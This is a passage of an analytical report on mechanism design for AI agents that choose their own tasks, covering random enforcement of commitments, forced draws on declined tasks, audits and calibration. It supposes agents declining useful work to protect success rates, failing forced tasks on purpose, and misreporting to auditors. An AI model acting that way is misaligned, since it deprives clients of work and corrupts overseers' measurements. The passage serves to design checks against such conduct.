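Another worry about letting workers choose is that those who pick easy jobs also do worse work. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, tested this with people who filled virtual grocery orders online for 5 cents each. The orders had one, three or ten items. The workers chose only the sequence of the jobs and had to finish all of them, so the experiments do not show what happens when workers can refuse hard jobs.

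In the first experiment, 100 workers freely chose which job to do next. They made errors in 17.2% of the medium jobs they picked ahead of an older, larger job, compared with 9.0% of the medium jobs they took in turn. Kagan did not randomise these choices, so the gap could reflect differences between workers who pick easy jobs and those who don't. When he compared jobs done by the same worker, the association was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Workers who often picked easy jobs had also needed more attempts in an opening round where everyone followed a fixed order. Kagan concludes that careless workers tend to choose easy jobs first, but that this choice does not cause their errors. A worker's choices can therefore help predict the quality of their work.

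The comparison within workers is imprecise, though. It relies on the 54 people whose results included at least one error, and it can't rule out an effect as large as the original association.

The second experiment provides better evidence on cause and effect, because Kagan randomly assigned 309 workers to three conditions:

| Who set the order | Jobs with errors |
|---|---|
| The worker | 11.4% |
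| The experimenter, oldest job first | 11.1% |
| The experimenter, easiest job first | 7.9% |

Starting with the easiest jobs reduced errors by about 30%, mostly among the weaker workers. This supports the view that this order does no harm in itself. But workers who chose their own order were no more accurate than those who followed the order of arrival, and they were less accurate than those told to start with the easiest jobs. Choice helped only the most capable workers, who became slower when they had to take the oldest job first. Kagan suggests that managers let top performers set their own order and give the others a fixed one. A client could treat agents the same way, if the result carries over from people to software.

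### When the agent's interests match the client's

The hunters and fishermen in Roy's model choose their occupations well because the market pays them for what they catch. But an agent that benefits from a high success rate may choose tasks that raise its score and leave useful work undone.

Suppose a completed task is worth $1 to the client, a failure costs the client $1, and the agent receives a tenth of each gain and pays a tenth of each loss. On the 40 hard tasks, B would complete 28 and fail 12, so the client would gain $16 and B would gain $1.60. A would complete 12 and fail 28, so both A and the client would lose money. B therefore accepts the hard tasks and A declines them, which is what the client wants. Both agents would profit from the easy tasks, but A expects to earn more from them and can outbid B. This gives the best division, with 85 completions.

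If the client instead rewards B for its selective success rate, B should decline the hard tasks, because accepting them would lower its rate from 80% to 76%. The client benefits from an attempt whenever the chance of success is greater than

cost of a failure / (value of a success + cost of a failure)

which is 50% here. The agent's success rate rises only if the chance is greater than its current rate. An agent with a better record therefore has reason to refuse more useful work.

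Paying a fee for each success does not always align these interests. If A and B receive the same fee for every completed task, both prefer easy ones. B prefers hard tasks only if they pay at least 1.14 times as much as easy ones, and A stays with easy tasks only if hard ones pay less than 3.17 times as much. An agent with negligible running costs would also attempt tasks it will almost certainly fail, unless it bears part of the cost of failure.

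Chiu and colleagues let language-model agents bid for work in a simulated job market. In most of their experiments, agents received a flat fee, so doing a job badly hurt only their reputation and later opportunities. When the researchers tied pay to the quality of the work, agents spent more time training and the market produced more value for its clients.

Under flat fees, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the posted budget. The platform ranked bids mainly by

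reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

so an agent that bid 55% of the budget could match a full-price rival whose reputation was 49% higher. A market with a formula like this can give work to a cheap agent when a better one is available. The simulation generated the quality of each job from a skill level, so it shows how agents respond to incentives but not how well they would do real work.

Even an agent whose pay matches the client's interests may protect its success rate if future clients hire based on that rate. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest ranking bidders partly by how closely their stated chances of success have matched their results. B could then take hard tasks at a stated chance of 70% without harming that part of its record, as long as it completed about 70% of them.

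## The case for enforcing a random part of what the agent promises

An agent that chooses its own work can use what it knows about its abilities, but the client still has to find out whether it did the work. Checking all of the work may take nearly as much effort as doing it. Random enforcement leaves the choice with the agent and limits the checking to a random part of what it promised. Because some promises go unchecked, the penalty for breaking one has to be large enough to offset the chance of not being caught.

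### The procedure

1. The agent declares its commitments. Each one names a task and a standard that someone else can check, such as settling refund request 4127 by Friday and paying the correct amount to the customer's original card.
2. The agent seals the list, so that nobody can add, drop or reword a commitment later. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
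3. A lottery draws some of the commitments. The agent must not be able to predict the result, so the random numbers have to come from a source it doesn't control, after it has sealed the list.
4. The evaluator checks the drawn commitments against the stated standards.
5. The agent collects rewards and pays penalties under rules that both sides accepted before the first step.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system with several of these parts. The company that provides an agent registers its promises as rules a program can test, and deposits money. Software records what the agent does, and the provider publishes hashes of those records. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a challenge and posts a bond. A verifier then compares the records with the hashes and tests whether the agent kept the promise, and users with valid claims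 are paid from the deposit. Because the verifier acts only on complaints, failures that no user notices cost the provider nothing, but a lottery would cover those too.

The evaluator must also decide what happens to commitments that the lottery doesn't draw. It can release the agent from them or leave them binding but unchecked. Suppose agent A from the earlier example lists the 60 easy tasks and the lottery draws a quarter of them. If the evaluator releases A from the rest, A does only the 15 drawn tasks and the evaluator checks them all, which suits tests on copies of old requests. If the commitments stay binding, A owes the client all 60, which suits live work. The evaluator must then hold the draw after the deadline, because an agent that knew the result earlier could do the 15 drawn tasks and skip the other 45.

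### When an agent keeps its promises

Suppose that the commitments stand, that the lottery draws each one with probability q, and that the agent pays a penalty L if the evaluator finds it broken. If breaking a commitment saves the agent an amount g, it does better by keeping it when

qL ≥ g

With q = 0.25 and L = $8, a broken promise costs the agent $2 on average, so it keeps any promise that costs less than $2 to keep. If the evaluator releases the agent from undrawn commitments before work starts, the agent knows that the remaining ones will be checked. It then keeps any promise that costs no more than the full $8 to keep (L ≥ g), and q no longer affects this decision.

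The first condition assumes that honest work always succeeds. An agent that succeeds with probability p when it tries, and never when it doesn't, can be penalized even if it tries, so it makes the effort only if pqL ≥ g. B completes 70% of hard tasks, so with an expected penalty of $2 it works on them only if the work costs at most $1.40. Checks can also be wrong. If a check catches a broken promise with probability d and wrongly fails a kept one with probability f, an agent whose work always succeeds keeps its promise when q(d − f)L ≥ g.

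*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* derives a similar condition for an agent that gains V when its partner accepts a proposal that breaks the rules, and loses L if an audit exposes it. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to write, misreporting doesn't pay when the probability of detection is at least

V / (V + L)

For a gain of $2 and a penalty of $8, this is 20%, compared with 25% under the earlier condition, because an agent caught in the audit also loses the gain.

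The paper tested the idea with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader and a risk manager. The trader made claims about things like its intent and level of risk, and the risk manager audited a random selection of them. The share of bad proposals that got through stayed low at every audit intensity and under different incentives. The paper takes this as evidence that audits deter misreporting. But if the share barely changes with the amount of auditing, the experiment can't show that the agents were responding to a threshold like the one above. Most of the effect may have come from requiring the trader to submit checkable claims at all, which the paper itself treats as more important than the strength of the audits.

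Detecting a dishonest agent can take far fewer checks than deterring each broken promise. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method for auditing companies that run language models for customers. The number of random checks it needs depends on how often the company cheats and how certain the auditor wants to be, not on the total number of requests. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and checking a dishonest response has a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 checks will catch the company at least once with 95% probability. If checking a dishonest response always exposed it, 29 checks would be enough.

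On a list of 10,000 commitments, however, 29 checks make q about 0.3%. To deter each broken promise separately, the penalty would have to be about 345 times what the agent saves by breaking it. An evaluator could instead exclude an agent after a single detected failure, which puts all its future business at stake. This is reasonable if only cheating can cause a failed check, as the example in *IMMACULATE* assumes. But an honest agent that fails 5% of its tasks would fail at least one of 29 checks 77% of the time.

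### Which promises an agent makes

Penalties alone would lead a cautious agent to promise nothing, so the evaluator also has to reward declarations. Suppose the agent earns a credit r for each commitment on its list. If the work itself costs nothing, declaring a task is worthwhile when

r > q(1 − p)L

or, put in terms of the agent's chance of success, when

p > 1 − r/(qL)

With r = $1, q = 0.25 and L = $8, the threshold is 0.5. Agent A declares the easy tasks, which it completes 95% of the time, and leaves out the hard ones, which it completes 30% of the time. Agent B declares all 100 tasks because it completes the easy ones 80% of the time and the hard ones 70% of the time.

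At these values, the agent's expected profit from a commitment is 2p − 1 dollars. That is also what the client gains on average if a success is worth $1 and a failure costs $1, so the agent declares the tasks that the client would want it to attempt. More generally, the two agree when

qL = r × (value of a success + cost of a failure) / value of a success

If a failure costs the client $3, the client wants the agent to attempt only tasks with at least a 75% chance of success. The evaluator then has to raise qL from $2 to $4.

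A's expected earnings are $54 from its 60 commitments, and B's are $52 from its 100. These totals reflect the net value of the work each agent takes on. They don't rank the agents by reliability, since B is more reliable over the whole pool but has lower expected earnings.

The cost of the work raises the threshold, especially if the agent must also keep its undrawn commitments. Suppose each task costs the agent $0.50. If it has to do everything on its list, the threshold becomes 1 − (1 − 0.50)/2, or 0.75, and B no longer declares the hard tasks. If the evaluator releases the agent from undrawn commitments, the agent does only a quarter of the work, and the threshold is about 0.56. An evaluator who wants the agent to keep undrawn commitments can restore the original threshold by adding $0.50 to the credit.

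### Why a cap on penalties requires more checking

In these formulas, a rare check with a large penalty has the same effect as a frequent check with a small one. Checking costs money, so an evaluator would like to make q very small and L very large. But the penalty may be limited to what the provider has deposited, and an agent that is penalized through lost business can't lose more than that business is worth.

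If the penalty can't exceed L_max, the evaluator has to check at least a share g/L_max of the commitments to make keeping them worthwhile. To keep tasks with a chance of success below t off the list, it has to check at least

q = r / ((1 − t) × L_max)

The table gives this minimum for a credit of $1.

| Largest possible penalty | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.75 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
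| $8 | 25% | 50% | not possible |
| $16 | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| $40 | 5% | 10% | 25% |

A smaller credit would reduce these figures, but it would give the agent less reason to promise tasks that take effort. It wouldn't change the minimum needed to make agents keep their promises, because that condition doesn't contain r.

A cap on total penalties can be harder to notice than a cap on each penalty. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes insurance that pays claims only from the available reserve. Suppose a provider with an $80 deposit declares 100 commitments, earns $100 in credits and does none of the work. The lottery draws 25 of the commitments, and the provider owes $200 in penalties. It can lose only its $80 deposit, so it still gains $20. The deposit should therefore at least equal all the credits the agent can earn from its list.

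### Deciding on each promise separately

Experimental economists have a similar problem when a participant makes several decisions. If they pay for all of them, the participant may balance a risky choice in one task with a safe choice in another, so neither choice shows what the person would have done in that task alone. One solution is to pay for a single decision that the experimenter picks at random afterwards. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proves that this is essentially the only payment rule that makes truthful choices optimal if the experimenter assumes only statewise monotonicity. A person satisfies this assumption if replacing one possible prize in a lottery with a prize they like better, while changing nothing else, always makes them like the lottery more.

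This supports the version of random enforcement that enforces one randomly drawn commitment and releases the agent from the rest. The agent can treat each commitment as if it were the only one, because no other commitment is enforced when that one is drawn.

The argument for random enforcement weakens when the evaluator draws many commitments, or when the undrawn ones remain binding. Paying for every decision also works under a different assumption, which Azrieli and colleagues call "no complementarities at the top": a person's favourite options in the separate problems, taken together, are also that person's favourite combination. An AI agent with a limited computing budget can violate this assumption, because it may be able to complete any one of ten long tasks but not all ten. Its best list of promises then differs from the set of tasks it would promise individually. A shared deposit has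 a similar effect, because further failures cost the agent nothing once the deposit is empty.

How the evaluator asks for the list can also matter. *Separated Decisions*, an experiment on paying participants for one randomly drawn choice, found that truthful choices were again optimal once the rows of a list appeared on separate screens in random order. An evaluator could similarly offer each task to a fresh copy of the agent. The copies could not plan around a shared budget, though, so this method suits the version that releases the agent from undrawn commitments better than the version in which all commitments stand.

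The theorem is about preferences, and it doesn't require anyone to know how likely they are to succeed. Under random enforcement, an agent that misjudges its own abilities can declare the wrong tasks even when it has no reason to misreport.

### Checking one part of a claim

A single commitment may have more parts than the evaluator can check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them.

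For example, suppose an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. The employer could ask the worker about both jobs, then toss a coin to decide which one to check. A worker who did well in both always gets hired, while one who did well in only one can claim both and has a 50% chance of being hired. The probability of a mistake is therefore 0 for a worker who did well in both jobs, 0.5 for one who did well only in the first, and 0.5 for one who did well only in the second. These add up to one, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule can bring the sum lower. Always checking the first job, for instance, catches every worker who did badly there but none who did badly only in the second, so the sum is still one.

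They also proved that the listener never needs anything more complicated than a fair coin. Depending on the case, the listener responds to each side of the coin by either rejecting the request or checking one of the facts. With two facts, the best rule leads to a mistake at most a third of the time.

Random checks cause fewer mistakes than fixed ones in some cases and more in others. Suppose each of two qualities is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. Asking the speaker to prove that one quality is at least 2/3 leads to a mistake 1/6 of the time, and no rule does better, while checking a random part of the speaker's claim leads to a mistake 1/4 of the time. But if the listener should accept when at least two of three yes-or-no facts hold, and every combination is equally likely, a random check is wrong 3/16 of the time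 and the best rule without randomness is wrong 1/4 of the time. In laboratory games based on this model, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, 2020) found that outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the listener or the speaker chose which part to verify.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a speaker who lies risks only the chance of acceptance. That is too pessimistic for an agent that can also lose a deposit. If the penalty equals what the agent gains from acceptance, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected profit from a false claim. The model is too optimistic in assuming that the speaker knows both facts and that one check reveals a fact with certainty. An agent may not know whether it handles complicated refunds well, and one successful refund wouldn't prove that it does.

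Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, showed that one random check can sometimes reveal everything. In their example, a firm cares about the sum of a programmer's skills in maths and coding but can test only one. The programmer reports what share of the total comes from maths, and the firm gives the maths test with a probability equal to that share.

Suppose the candidate's true skills are 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding. An honest candidate reports that maths makes up two thirds of the total. If the firm tests maths and finds 0.6, it infers that coding is 0.3, and a coding test would likewise lead it to the correct total of 0.9. A candidate who claims that the skills are equal gets each test half the time. The firm then infers a total of 1.2 after a maths test and 0.6 after a coding test. The average is still 0.9, so the candidate gains nothing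 by lying.

This works for any number of skills when their values add up. Carroll and Egorov also extend the result to payoffs where each skill is worth less if the others are strong. The result fails when skills are worth more in combination. If the candidate's payoff depends on the level of the weaker skill, or on the product of the two levels, someone with one strong skill gains a lot by claiming two. To deter everyone with a single strong skill, the firm would have to test both skills with certainty, but it can run only one test.

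Many agent tasks succeed only if every step does. An agent that finds the right flight but can't complete the payment has not made a booking. If its commitment depends on both steps, checking one at random doesn't show whether the other succeeded, so the evaluator should check the finished booking instead.

The incentive to tell the truth can also fail when only a high estimate is rewarded. Carroll and Egorov proved that their method still works for a candidate who dislikes risk, because lying turns a certain result into a gamble. But if a marketplace shortlists only agents with an estimated total above 1, an agent with a true total of 0.9 would never make the list by telling the truth, and would make it half the time by claiming equal skills.

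In Carroll and Egorov's model, the sender knows its own skills exactly and the test measures them without error. They note that in a real exam a single question may be too noisy and students may not know their relative strengths, so several questions would be better. AI agents need even more, since a hundred independent tasks still leave a wide margin of error around a success rate. The choice of method also matters when agents are slightly wrong about themselves. If the firm asks for exact skill levels and treats any mismatch as proof of the worst possible type, an honest candidate who makes a tiny error is judged to be that type. Asking only for relative strengths keeps the effect of a small error small.

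### Double or nothing

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule for people who label data online. Workers can answer or skip each question. The employer hides a few test questions with known answers at random among the rest, and pays workers according to their results on those. The employer wants workers to answer only when their confidence of being right is above a threshold T.

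A worker's payment starts at a small amount. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies it by 1/T, a skipped test question leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to the minimum. With T = 0.5, three test questions, a maximum of 80 cents and a minimum of zero, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. Answering a test question with confidence p multiplies the expected payment by p/T. This exceeds 1 only if p exceeds T, so the worker gains by answering exactly when the employer wants an answer.

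Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that gives workers the right incentive and also pays the minimum when a worker gets every attempted test question wrong. A simpler, additive rule pays a full share of the budget for each correct answer, T times a share for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. It gives the same incentive but pays more to workers who make no effort. With two possible answers per question and the figures above, a worker who guesses at random earns an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplicative one. A worker who skips everything receives the same amounts. Shah and Zhou report a significant drop in error rates, at the same or lower cost, in preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs.

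Crowdsourcing platforms typically let employers pay workers but not fine them. The rule therefore puts the worker's accumulated earnings at risk, and an evaluator could do the same with an agent that has no deposit. The threshold doesn't depend on the share of questions that are tests, because correct answers, wrong answers and skips count only on test questions. Under random enforcement, the threshold is likewise independent of q if the evaluator pays the credit r only for drawn commitments and the work costs nothing. It is then 1 − r/L, so a credit of $1 and a penalty of $2 give a threshold of 0.5. A cost of $0.50 per task raises the threshold to 0.75, still at any q, if the evaluator releases the agent from undrawn commitments. If the agent must fulfil those too, it does all the work but receives credits only for the drawn commitments, so the threshold depends on q.

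The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the worker maximises expected pay, and that confidence in one answer is independent of confidence in the others. All three assumptions can fail for agents. A customer complaint may have several acceptable resolutions, and a language model may not act to maximise its pay. The independence assumption is also easy to violate, because one faulty tool can make an agent fail many tasks at once.

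Suppose a test has two questions, T is 0.5, and an agent has a 45% chance of answering each correctly. If the results are independent, answering both multiplies the expected payment by 4 × 0.45², or 0.81, so the agent skips them as intended. If the answers are always both right or both wrong, the factor is 4 × 0.45, or 1.8, and the agent answers both.

### Timid, correlated and vague commitments

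Correlated failures also matter under the simpler rule with a fixed penalty. They don't change the average loss if the agent can pay every penalty, but they do if its deposit is limited. Suppose an agent declares 100 tasks that will either all succeed, with a probability of 40%, or all fail. With a $120 deposit, it expects to lose 0.6 × $120, or $72, and earns $100 in credits, so it declares them all. If it had to pay every penalty, it would expect to lose $120 and wouldn't declare them. The evaluator also learns less from its checks when failures are correlated. If one payment tool determines the result of all 60 of A's commitments, checking 15 of them provides little more information than checking one.

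An agent can also commit to too few tasks. If future clients look at the share of promises it kept, it may leave out tasks well above the threshold, as a surgeon whose death rate is public may turn away risky patients. It may also underrate itself, as GPT-5.2 did in Fradkin and Krishnan's auctions, and leave out tasks it could have completed. A larger credit encourages longer lists, but it also rewards trivially easy commitments, which can then take up more of the random draws. The evaluator can learn directly about the tasks the agent left out only by adding forced draws, however many commitments it checks.

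Vague wording weakens the penalty. An agent might promise to handle a refund request "appropriately", which is hard to prove false. Suppose the agent avoids half the penalties it should pay because its promises are vague. The expected penalty for a failed commitment then falls from $2 to $1, which only equals the credit. The threshold falls from 0.5 to zero, so the agent can profitably promise any task it has some chance of completing. Checking twice as many commitments would restore the threshold, but only if the evaluator can still prove some failures despite the wording.

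A better remedy is to make the standard precise before the agent seals its list. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists policy checkability as one of five dimensions of whether people can hold an agent to account afterwards. Two others are action recoverability and evidence integrity, which matter because a precise promise is of little use without trustworthy records of what the agent did. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, providers can derive testable rules from written policies or regulations, by hand or with a language model. But the provider then writes the standard for its own agent and gains from making it lenient. The evaluator could instead write the standards and let the agent choose only the tasks. Even then, a rule that a program can test may cover less than the client wants. It could confirm that the airline paid $240 to the right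 card by Friday, but not that the customer was owed $240.

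## The case for also testing the agent on tasks it declined

Forced draws provide evidence about the 40 hard tasks that agent A leaves off its list, which random enforcement does not. In a forced draw, a lottery assigns the agent each declined task anyway with a small, known probability e. Setting e to zero gives ordinary self-selection, and setting it to one makes the agent attempt every task, as in exam experiments that ask students to choose questions and then answer all of them.

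Forced draws would also expose some failures that an agent could otherwise hide. In *The Confidence Game*, an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, get itself rejected and leave no evidence of the weakness.

### Estimating reliability from a few forced draws

The Horvitz–Thompson principle applies here with an inclusion probability of 1 for accepted tasks and e for declined ones. In a pool of N tasks,

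estimated reliability = (successes on accepted tasks + successes on forced draws / e) / N

Agent A accepts the 60 easy tasks and completes 57 of them on average. With e = 0.1, the lottery assigns it about four of the 40 hard tasks, and it completes 1.2 of those on average. Each success on a hard task counts as ten, so the average estimate is (57 + 12)/100 = 69%, which is correct.

A single estimate can be far from that average. About 30% of the time, A completes none of its forced tasks and the estimate is close to 57%. One success brings it to about 67% and two to about 77%. If p is the agent's chance of completing each task and the results are independent, the variance of the estimate is

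(Σ p(1 − p) over accepted tasks + Σ (p/e − p²) over declined tasks) / N²

For A, the variance is (2.85 + 116.4)/10,000. Its square root, the standard error, measures the typical size of the error and is about 11 percentage points. It would be about 3 points if A attempted all 100 tasks.

A larger e makes the estimate more accurate but results in more failed work. The last column of the table compares each value of e with giving all the hard tasks to agent B, which completes 70% of them.

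| e | Forced draws | Standard error | Failed forced draws | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 15.5 points | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10.9 points | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.7 points | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.8 points | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 40 | 3.4 points | 28 | 16 |

As in a full lottery, halving the error takes about four times as many draws, which here also means about four times as many failures. When e is small, the standard error is roughly

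share of the pool declined × √(p / number of forced draws)

The accuracy therefore depends mainly on the number of forced draws, so a client with a lot of work can use a very small e. If an airline has 10,000 requests with the same mix of difficulty, A declines 4,000 of them. With e = 0.01, the airline forces about 40 of those and gets a standard error of 3.5 points. It loses about 16 of the 8,500 completions that the best division of work would produce.

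A small client can improve the estimate slightly by drawing exactly four of the 40 declined tasks at random, instead of deciding at random whether to test each one. Every task still has a 10% chance of being tested, but the number tested no longer varies, and the standard error falls from 10.9 to 9.3 points.

The evaluator can also use a lower e for tasks where a failure would do more damage. But if it sets e to zero for tasks too dangerous to force on an agent, the estimate covers only the rest of the pool.

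### Letting participants choose their odds

Economists have proposed a similar mix of choice and chance for experiments on people. *Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) covers experiments whose results depend on participants' effort, which the researchers can't observe. An ordinary randomised trial gives a consistent answer for its own participants, but that answer may not apply to people who make a different amount of effort. In a selective trial, participants' choices shift their odds in the lottery for the treatment and reveal what they believe about it.

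Suppose researchers test a fertiliser and let each farmer choose between an 80% and a 20% chance of receiving it, with a small fee for the better odds. Farmers who expect the fertiliser to work are more likely to pay. Some farmers in each group will receive it and some won't, so the researchers can measure its effect separately for those who paid and those who didn't. This works only if the farmers care about the odds they choose, the researchers know those odds, and neither choice guarantees or rules out receiving the fertiliser.

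Forced draws apply the same idea to tasks. Accepting a task raises the agent's chance of getting it from e to 1. The evaluator can compare the agent's results on tasks it accepted with its results on tasks it declined but was given anyway. Agent A completes 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its choices help predict which tasks it will complete. An agent that completed 90% of both would be declining tasks for no good reason.

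Because A always gets the tasks it accepts, the client learns nothing about how B would have handled them. The client could find out by sending a random tenth of A's accepted tasks to B. In the example, this would move six easy tasks from A to B and reduce the number of completed tasks by about 0.9.

Effort also matters in a selective trial. If A completes only 30% of its forced draws, it may lack the ability, or it may have made little effort on tasks it had declined.

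### Honest forecasts and untested options

When an agent declines a task, it is in effect forecasting that it would do badly. Research on decision markets helps explain why the client has to test some of these forecasts. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, experts forecast the result of each option, and the decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Only the chosen option produces a result, so nobody can check the forecasts about the others.

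Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed how an expert can exploit this. In their example, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. The client picks the option with the better forecast and pays the expert according to the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. If the expert is honest, the client picks the first option and the expert's average score is −0.69. If the expert claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the client picks the second, which is worse for the client but easier to predict, and the expert's average score rises to −0.56.

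Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, proved that a decision market can make honesty about every option the uniquely best policy only if each option has a positive probability of selection. Otherwise an expert has no reason to be accurate about an option that the client will never try. Any set of positive probabilities will do if the client divides the expert's score by the probability of the option it took:

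payment = ordinary score / probability of choosing that option

Suppose the client in the example takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If each score is divided by the probability that the client takes that option, the expert's average payment is the sum of its average scores on both options, whichever one it steers the client towards. The expert averages −1.26 if it is honest and −1.48 if it lies, so it no longer gains by lying.

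Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting its mark by the inverse of that chance. Forced draws use the same weighting.

The theorem applies to experts who care only about their average payment and consider each forecast separately, instead of misleading others now to profit later. The experts must also have no outside stake in the client's choice and be able to influence the outcome only through their forecasts. With a single expert, some rules that occasionally exclude an option still work, but Chen and colleagues think this exception is unlikely to be useful in practice.

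Very small probabilities also risk large losses. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), the decision-maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of choosing some option can approach zero, because the payment for that option grows as its probability shrinks.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) objects that, in practice, people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random and may not know the exact probabilities they use. A client could have the same trouble with forced draws, since it may want to cancel one that involves an important customer. Cancelling would mean the true probability is no longer e, which biases the estimate. Instead of cancelling, the client could run A on a copy of the request while B serves the customer, provided A behaves the same way on copies.

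Some methods avoid the randomness. Hudson scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss, and proves that the client can then always take the best option. But the main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is difficult to satisfy when A knows something about its own competence that B doesn't. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a fixed decision rule can also work if forecasters report at the same time, without seeing the reports that the client will use to judge them. This result requires shared background beliefs and some technical conditions.

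A client that only wants the work done doesn't need to test the agent on tasks it declined. Chen and colleagues show that such a client can offer a single expert a share of the profit, ask for a recommendation and always follow it. Sharing gains and losses with agents works in a similar way, but it gives the client no results from the tasks they decline.

### Failing on purpose

An agent breaks one of the conditions of the decision-market theorem because it carries out the task it forecasts, so it can make a pessimistic forecast come true by failing.

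This is a serious problem if the evaluator uses forced draws only to judge whether the agent was right to decline. Suppose B declines the 40 hard tasks to keep its success rate at 80%, and the evaluator fines it $2 for needless caution each time it completes a forced task. On each draw, B expects to pay $1.40 if it tries and nothing if it fails on purpose. If it fails all four, it also appears to be an excellent judge of its own limits, although it could have completed 28 of the 40 tasks.

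The remedy is to count forced draws in the score, each at its full weight. The table shows each agent's expected score, with e = 0.1, if it makes an honest effort on every task it gets.

| What the agent does and how the evaluator scores it | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 tasks | 69% | 76% |
| Declines hard tasks, forced draws left out | 95% | 80% |
| Declines hard tasks, each forced draw counts once | 91% | 79% |
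| Declines hard tasks, each forced draw counts ten times | 69% | 76% |

With the full weight, B's expected score falls from 76% to 48% if it deliberately fails its forced draws. Each success adds ten points to its score. An evaluator that also wants to penalize needless caution has to keep the penalty below the value of those ten points to the agent.

The weighting also removes the incentive to decline hard tasks to raise the score. If the agent accepts a task that it would complete with probability p, the task adds p/N to its expected score. If it declines, it is still tested on the task with probability e, and the task then adds p/(eN) on average, so the expected contribution is again p/N.

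But an agent that cares only about its expected score now has no reason to choose well either, so the client has to provide one through payment. If the agent shares a tenth of the client's gains and losses, as in the earlier example, A expects to lose 4 cents on a hard task if it accepts and 0.4 cents if it declines, so it declines. B expects to earn 4 cents by accepting and 0.4 cents by declining, so it accepts. The forced draws reduce the difference between a good choice and a bad one by 10% but don't reverse it. They also let B take hard tasks without harming its score.

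This argument assumes that the agent aims for a high average score. An agent that has to reach a fixed mark may take more risk. If a marketplace gives a badge to every agent with an estimated reliability of at least 75%, A earns the badge about 5% of the time by accepting all 100 tasks and about 32% of the time by declining the hard ones, because declining them makes its estimate noisier. Drawing exactly four tasks doesn't solve this. The marketplace needs many more forced draws, or it could require the lower end of the margin of error to reach 75%.

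The heavy weight on forced draws can also encourage an agent to spend too much effort on them. Suppose A could raise its chance on a hard task from 30% to 50% by using three times as much computing power. It might do this only on forced draws, where a success counts ten times. Its estimated reliability would then be 77%, one point above B's, although it would still complete only 69% of the pool with its usual effort.

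The evaluator can limit computing power, or give each forced task to a fresh copy of the agent with no record of the earlier refusal. A copy that can't tell forced tasks from accepted ones has no reason to treat them differently. This is an advantage over experiments on people, who remember what they chose. But if the agent always declines complicated refunds, a fresh copy that receives one may still infer that the task was forced.

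## Do AI agents know which tasks they can complete?

Letting an agent choose its work helps a client most if the agent can tell in advance which tasks it will complete. Researchers have tested this mainly on programming tasks, by asking a language model for its chance of success and comparing the answer with the result. The models usually overestimate their chances greatly. An agent can still choose well if its estimates are higher for the tasks it will complete than for those it will fail.

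### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of completing. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it goes on to complete than to those it fails.

An agent can be well calibrated but unable to rank tasks by its chance of success, or the reverse. Agent A from the earlier example completes 69% of the task pool. If it gave every task a 69% chance of success, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose between tasks. If it gave each easy task 100% and each hard one 35%, it would overstate every chance by five points but still rank the easy tasks above the hard ones.

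Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They pair every task the agent completed with every task it failed. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the agent stated a higher chance of success for the completed task, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks:

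| Stated chance | Result |
|---|---|
| 90% | Completed |
| 80% | Completed |
| 70% | Failed |
| 60% | Completed |
| 50% | Failed |

Pairing each of the three completed tasks with each of the two failed ones gives six pairs. The agent gave the completed task the higher estimate in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the sixth, it gave the completed task 60% and the failed one 70%. Its average estimate is 70%, but it completes 60% of the tasks. Subtracting ten points from every estimate would correct the average and leave the AUROC at 0.83.

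Calibration still matters if the agent decides which tasks to accept. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, an agent that overstates its chances by 30 points will accept tasks it has as little as a 20% chance of completing. A client with records of past results can correct for this, for example by giving the agent only tasks for which it states a chance of at least 80%. But no such adjustment can show which tasks the agent is more likely to complete if its estimates don't already rank them.

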